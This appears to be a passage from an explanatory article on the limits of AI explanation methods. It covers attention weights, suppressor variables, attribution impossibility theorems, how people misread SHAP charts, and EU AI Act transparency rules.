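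One of their texts includes the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden". The model's attention was on the word "garden" in Sandra's sentence. Suppose that, before weighting, the vector for each "garden" adds 2.0 to the score of the answer "garden", and every other word adds nothing. Attention weights of 0.8 on the "garden" in Sandra's sentence and 0.1 on the one in John's then give a score of 1.8. Swapping the two weights gives the same score, but would suggest that the model had found the answer in the sentence about John, who is the wrong person.

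Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation. If several sets of weights give the same prediction, none of them can be the only possible explanation, but the original weights can still be one explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without retraining the rest of the model, and proposed tests of their own. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, describes three results:

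- On some datasets, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as the learned weights. Attention hardly matters for those tasks, so they are a poor place to test whether it explains anything.
- A simpler network that received the original model's learned weights did significantly better than one that trained without them. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful.
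- Training a whole model to make the same predictions with very different weights proved difficult, and success depended on the task.

The weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter found through adversarial training performed poorly in the simpler network. This is good evidence that learned weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the word with the largest weight is the most important. Serrano and Smith tested the link between weight and importance more directly in 2019 by removing words. According to the survey, removing the words with the highest weights usually had more effect than removing those with the lowest, but on film and business reviews the researchers often had to remove many words before the decision changed.

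Later work has not settled the matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) finds that attention is robust to this kind of manipulation and suggests that it could stand in for an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory does not definitively support either side.

Researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and uses the model's attention over the sentences of the case to explain each prediction. The paper also checks whether the prediction changes when the sentences with the highest weights are removed. This check is more useful than the general debate about such explanations because it tests the explanation on the model that people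 will use.

### Features that matter only to the model

Even a correct account of what a model relies on can mislead a reader about the world. Suppose one feature of a photograph, x₁, measures the redness above the bird's head. It is the sum of the comb, which adds 1 for a chicken and 0 for other birds, and the redness of the light, which is stronger at sunset. Another feature, x₂, measures the light alone, from a white wall in the background. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the comb:

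$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2$$

This model is always right, and it gives the light a weight of −1, even though the light contains no information about whether the bird is a chicken or a duck. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no association with the answer, but it helps a model remove a disturbance from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature example of this kind, which follows earlier work by Haufe and colleagues.

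Suppose half the birds are chickens and the average redness of the light is 0.75, so x₁ averages 1.25. A photograph of a duck near sunset has x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 1.2. If we switch each feature to its comparison value independently of the others, each Shapley value in a model this simple is the feature's weight times the feature's value minus its average.

| Feature | Value | Average | Weight | Contribution |
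|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redness above the head | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Redness of the light | 1.2 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.45 |

The output is 0, which is 0.5 below the average, and the light accounts for nine tenths of that difference. A farmer could easily read this as "red light is a sign that the bird isn't a chicken", which is false.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that many popular attribution methods have this problem. It cites a proof by Kindermans and colleagues that, for linear models, gradient-based methods and two other well-known techniques return the weights, which include the −1 for the light. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) built a benchmark in which a feature counts as important only if it is statistically associated with the answer. Many popular methods did poorly on it. The benchmark used linear data, so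 it doesn't show how often suppressors mislead people who study image classifiers.

A defender of these methods can answer that the attribution is correct because the model does use the light. Changing x₂ without changing x₁ would change the output, so an attribution of zero would misdescribe the model. This seems right, and it means that the two sides define importance differently. Defenders call a feature important if the model uses it, while critics call it important if it is informative about the bird on its own. In this example, a feature's covariance with the output shows whether it is informative on its own. The covariance is 0.25 for the redness above the head and zero for the light.

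The difference affects what a developer should do. Straw is associated with chickens in the training photographs but isn't part of the bird, so removing it from the pictures may make a model more reliable on other farms. Removing the light feature because it looks equally irrelevant would make the model worse. It could no longer tell a duck in red light from a chicken in ordinary light, since both can have an x₁ of 1.2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods* warns that explanation methods don't distinguish between these two kinds of feature, so the developer has to know how the data was produced.

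### Whether an attribution shows what would change the output

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what to do differently. If an explanation gives her income a positive value, she may assume that a higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this doesn't follow for a large group of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a comparison input to the actual one.

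The methods in this group are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the comparison data. They are also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone.

Two invented models that use only income show why completeness causes trouble. The applicant earns €50,000, and the comparison data consist of two people, one earning €20,000 and the other €80,000.

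| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 (comparison) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| €45,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| €50,000 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| €55,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| €80,000 (comparison) | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The comparison scores average 0.50 in both models, so income gets an attribution of 0.10 in both. But earning more would improve the applicant's score under model A and worsen it under model B. Income can also get an attribution of zero when a raise would improve her score, which would happen in model A if the comparison scores were 0.30 and 0.90.

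Bilodeau and colleagues show that anyone can construct such pairs for neural networks of reasonable size, whatever local behaviour and attribution they choose. They treat the applicant's question as a statistical test that has to distinguish two kinds of model, such as rising and falling ones. Specificity is the test's worst-case chance of being right about a model of one kind, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance for the other. For any test that uses only the attribution,

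$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The values alone were not enough to support that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was wrong.

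A theorem about every model a network could represent may not apply to the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, took 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time to see how the output changed. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing when used to judge whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the output depended much on it. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method did clearly better than guessing on images.

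Defenders can also say that SHAP was never meant to answer the applicant's question. In both models, an attribution of 0.10 correctly represents how far her income puts her score above the comparison average. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't justify the people who use it to give advice. The paper also acknowledges limits to its theorem, since every method it considers recovers the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and gradients are reliable for very small changes.

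The paper suggests testing the model directly instead. To find out whether a raise of €5,000 would help, a bank can change the income in the application and run the model again. This takes much more computation when many features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, each varying by 5 percent, the paper estimates that about 20,000 runs would have a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a change of more than 1 percent in the output, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. But the applicant's question involves only her income, so a few runs would answer it better than the attribution does.

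### Exact numbers and their gist

Even when an output or an attribution has a clear meaning, people don't necessarily keep the number in mind. Broniatowski's 2021 report for NIST, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory in which people form several mental versions of a number at once. A verbatim version keeps the exact value, while a gist keeps only what the value means to them. According to the theory, people prefer to decide using the least precise version that still distinguishes their options.

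| Version | For "chicken: 65.9%" | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical gist | There is some chance that it isn't a chicken | Deciding whether to look again |
| Ordinal gist | A chicken is more likely than a duck | Naming the most likely bird |
| Verbatim | 0.659 | Calculating expected costs |

People need knowledge to form a good gist of a number. In one of the report's invented examples, a classifier that chooses between two equally common classes is right 52.4 percent of the time. An expert sees that this is hardly better than a coin toss and concludes that the classifier has essentially no accuracy. The expert also notices that another classifier, which is right only 26.7 percent of the time, would be right 73.3 percent of the time if all its answers were reversed. A novice who ranks the classifiers by their percentages would choose the first, even though the second is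 more useful.

Broniatowski uses gists to separate interpretation from explanation. NIST later defined interpretability in a similar way, as meaning for a purpose. Suppose a system estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that a patient with a sore throat has a bacterial infection, and recommends no antibiotics. An explanation would list the symptoms, their weights and the sum, while an interpretation would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects and could add to resistance that harms others. Broniatowski recommends giving users no more detail than the decision requires.

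That advice is risky because whoever writes the gist also makes part of the decision. A doctor who considers a missed infection ten times as bad as an unnecessary prescription has a threshold of about 9.1 percent, the same as the clinic that refers patients for tests. She would prescribe at 10 percent but not at 5 percent, and calling both "virtually nil" hides that difference from her. The report itself acknowledges that an expert might prescribe anyway because it is better to be safe than sorry.

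More detail doesn't always help. The report cites an experiment in which a transparent model with few features did not improve people's predictions and may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. It also argues that people differ in how well they can interpret technical detail, so a display that suits a developer may confuse a doctor.

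### Data scientists who misread their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how specialists read explanations, in three stages. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched eleven others use an explanation tool, and surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning.

The data came from a 1994 US census, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The team planted problems like those from the interviews. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, as might happen if someone filled in missing values carelessly. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM), a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, which people can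 look at directly.

The eleven people in the second stage found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One person who saw the peak at 38 commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. A SHAP user noticed that the values were in log-odds and didn't fully understand them, but supposed there must be a good reason for a popular tool to show them.

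In the survey, the team asked people to describe what the charts' axes represented. These are the results for the axis that showed each feature's score:

| Description of the score axis | One prediction | One feature | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong or no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

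People in the last row often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct labels.

About half of the survey's participants unknowingly received charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants, which is somewhat reassuring. But they found the explanations no less reasonable and were about as willing to put the model to use. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicion.

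Explanations may still be useful despite these results. GAM users answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. People who were more confident that they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49).

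One weakness of the study is that SHAP and the GAM explained different models, so the comparison isn't purely one of presentation. Some participants may also have understood more than they wrote, since describing an axis in words is harder than using it. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate a general understanding of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores. Participants also had no real stake in the model, and people may read explanations more carefully when a mistake would affect them.

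Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, cite research in which explanations could make people without technical training more likely to accept a system's answer, whether or not it was right. They think better explanations won't be enough, because an explanation's meaning also depends on the reader's identity, colleagues and situation. A doctor may read the same chart differently if she has just treated a patient with similar symptoms. They also propose that people tend to stop looking for an accurate explanation once they find a plausible one, and that the order in which people see explanations affects what they understand. These claims come from a theory of how people in organisations make sense of events, and the paper doesn't test them. One of their suggestions is to have each member of a medical team review the model's diagnosis individually before the team discusses it.

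### An explanation passes through two readers

Often one person runs an explanation method and another needs the explanation. In Zhong's framework GFGE, an analyst first reads the evidence from a system (sense-reading), then selects some of it and presents it to someone else (sense-giving). The recipient reads her account using his own background knowledge and may take it to mean something different.

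In the loan example, an analyst may know that an attribution of 0.10 compares the applicant with two other people. She tells the applicant that his income "counted in his favour", which is accurate but leaves out the comparison. He concludes that a higher income would have got him the loan, which is false under model B.

GFGE divides the work that produces an explanation into five roles. Three cover the interpretation of the data, the model and the output, a fourth covers any additional analysis such as SHAP, and a fifth selects the claims to present. These roles label operations and not whole methods, so a single method can use the same role several times. Each claim gets a record of where it came from and what it depends on. For the beak, such a record might contain the following:

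| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The beak added 0.222 to the probability of "chicken" |
| Source | The model's outputs for four combinations of comb and beak |
| Operation | Shapley values |
| Earlier records it uses | The four recorded outputs |
| Scope | This photograph |
| Assumptions | The comparison picture shows neither a comb nor a beak |
| Limitations | Doesn't show whether the answer would change without the beak |

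The framework marks a claim as unresolved if the question requires it and it has no recorded source. For example, a program may find that the applicant would get the loan if he had worked for his employer for ten more years. The record can show exactly how the program found this without establishing that he could act on it, so an answer to "what should I do?" would be incomplete.

This would make it easier to find out where a misunderstanding began, and Zhong explicitly bars the fifth role from adding new claims. But the record helps only if someone reads it, and a short summary is most likely to leave out the limitations in the last row. Zhong presents the framework as conceptual and tests only whether it can describe a variety of methods. Fitting a method into the five roles doesn't show that its explanation is true or that anyone understands it, so someone would still have to ask the applicant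 what he took from the account.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether a person should get a loan, to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps deployers interpret the output.

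Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers.

The Act doesn't define "interpret" or state what makes an interpretation correct. If a credit model returns 0.2, a correct reading could be that the applicant belongs to the class "low risk", that 20 percent of similar applicants default, or that the bank should refuse the loan. The required instructions cover some of what a contract needs, such as the intended purpose and, where appropriate, the kind of input data. But Article 13 doesn't expressly require a provider to state whether a number is a calibrated probability, and neither article sets a test of whether the overseers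 have understood it. Zhong notes that the Act also doesn't require the same kind of explanation for every output. Even if a provider supplied a SHAP chart and a manual, the survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests that many readers would misunderstand the chart.

Articles 13 and 14 are mainly for the organisation that uses the system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. American credit law is more specific about what applicants must be told. According to Broniatowski, its rules require a lender that refuses credit to disclose the main reasons and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used SHAP to select those reasons would have to be careful, because the model may still have used a factor whose SHAP value is near zero.

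The European requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.
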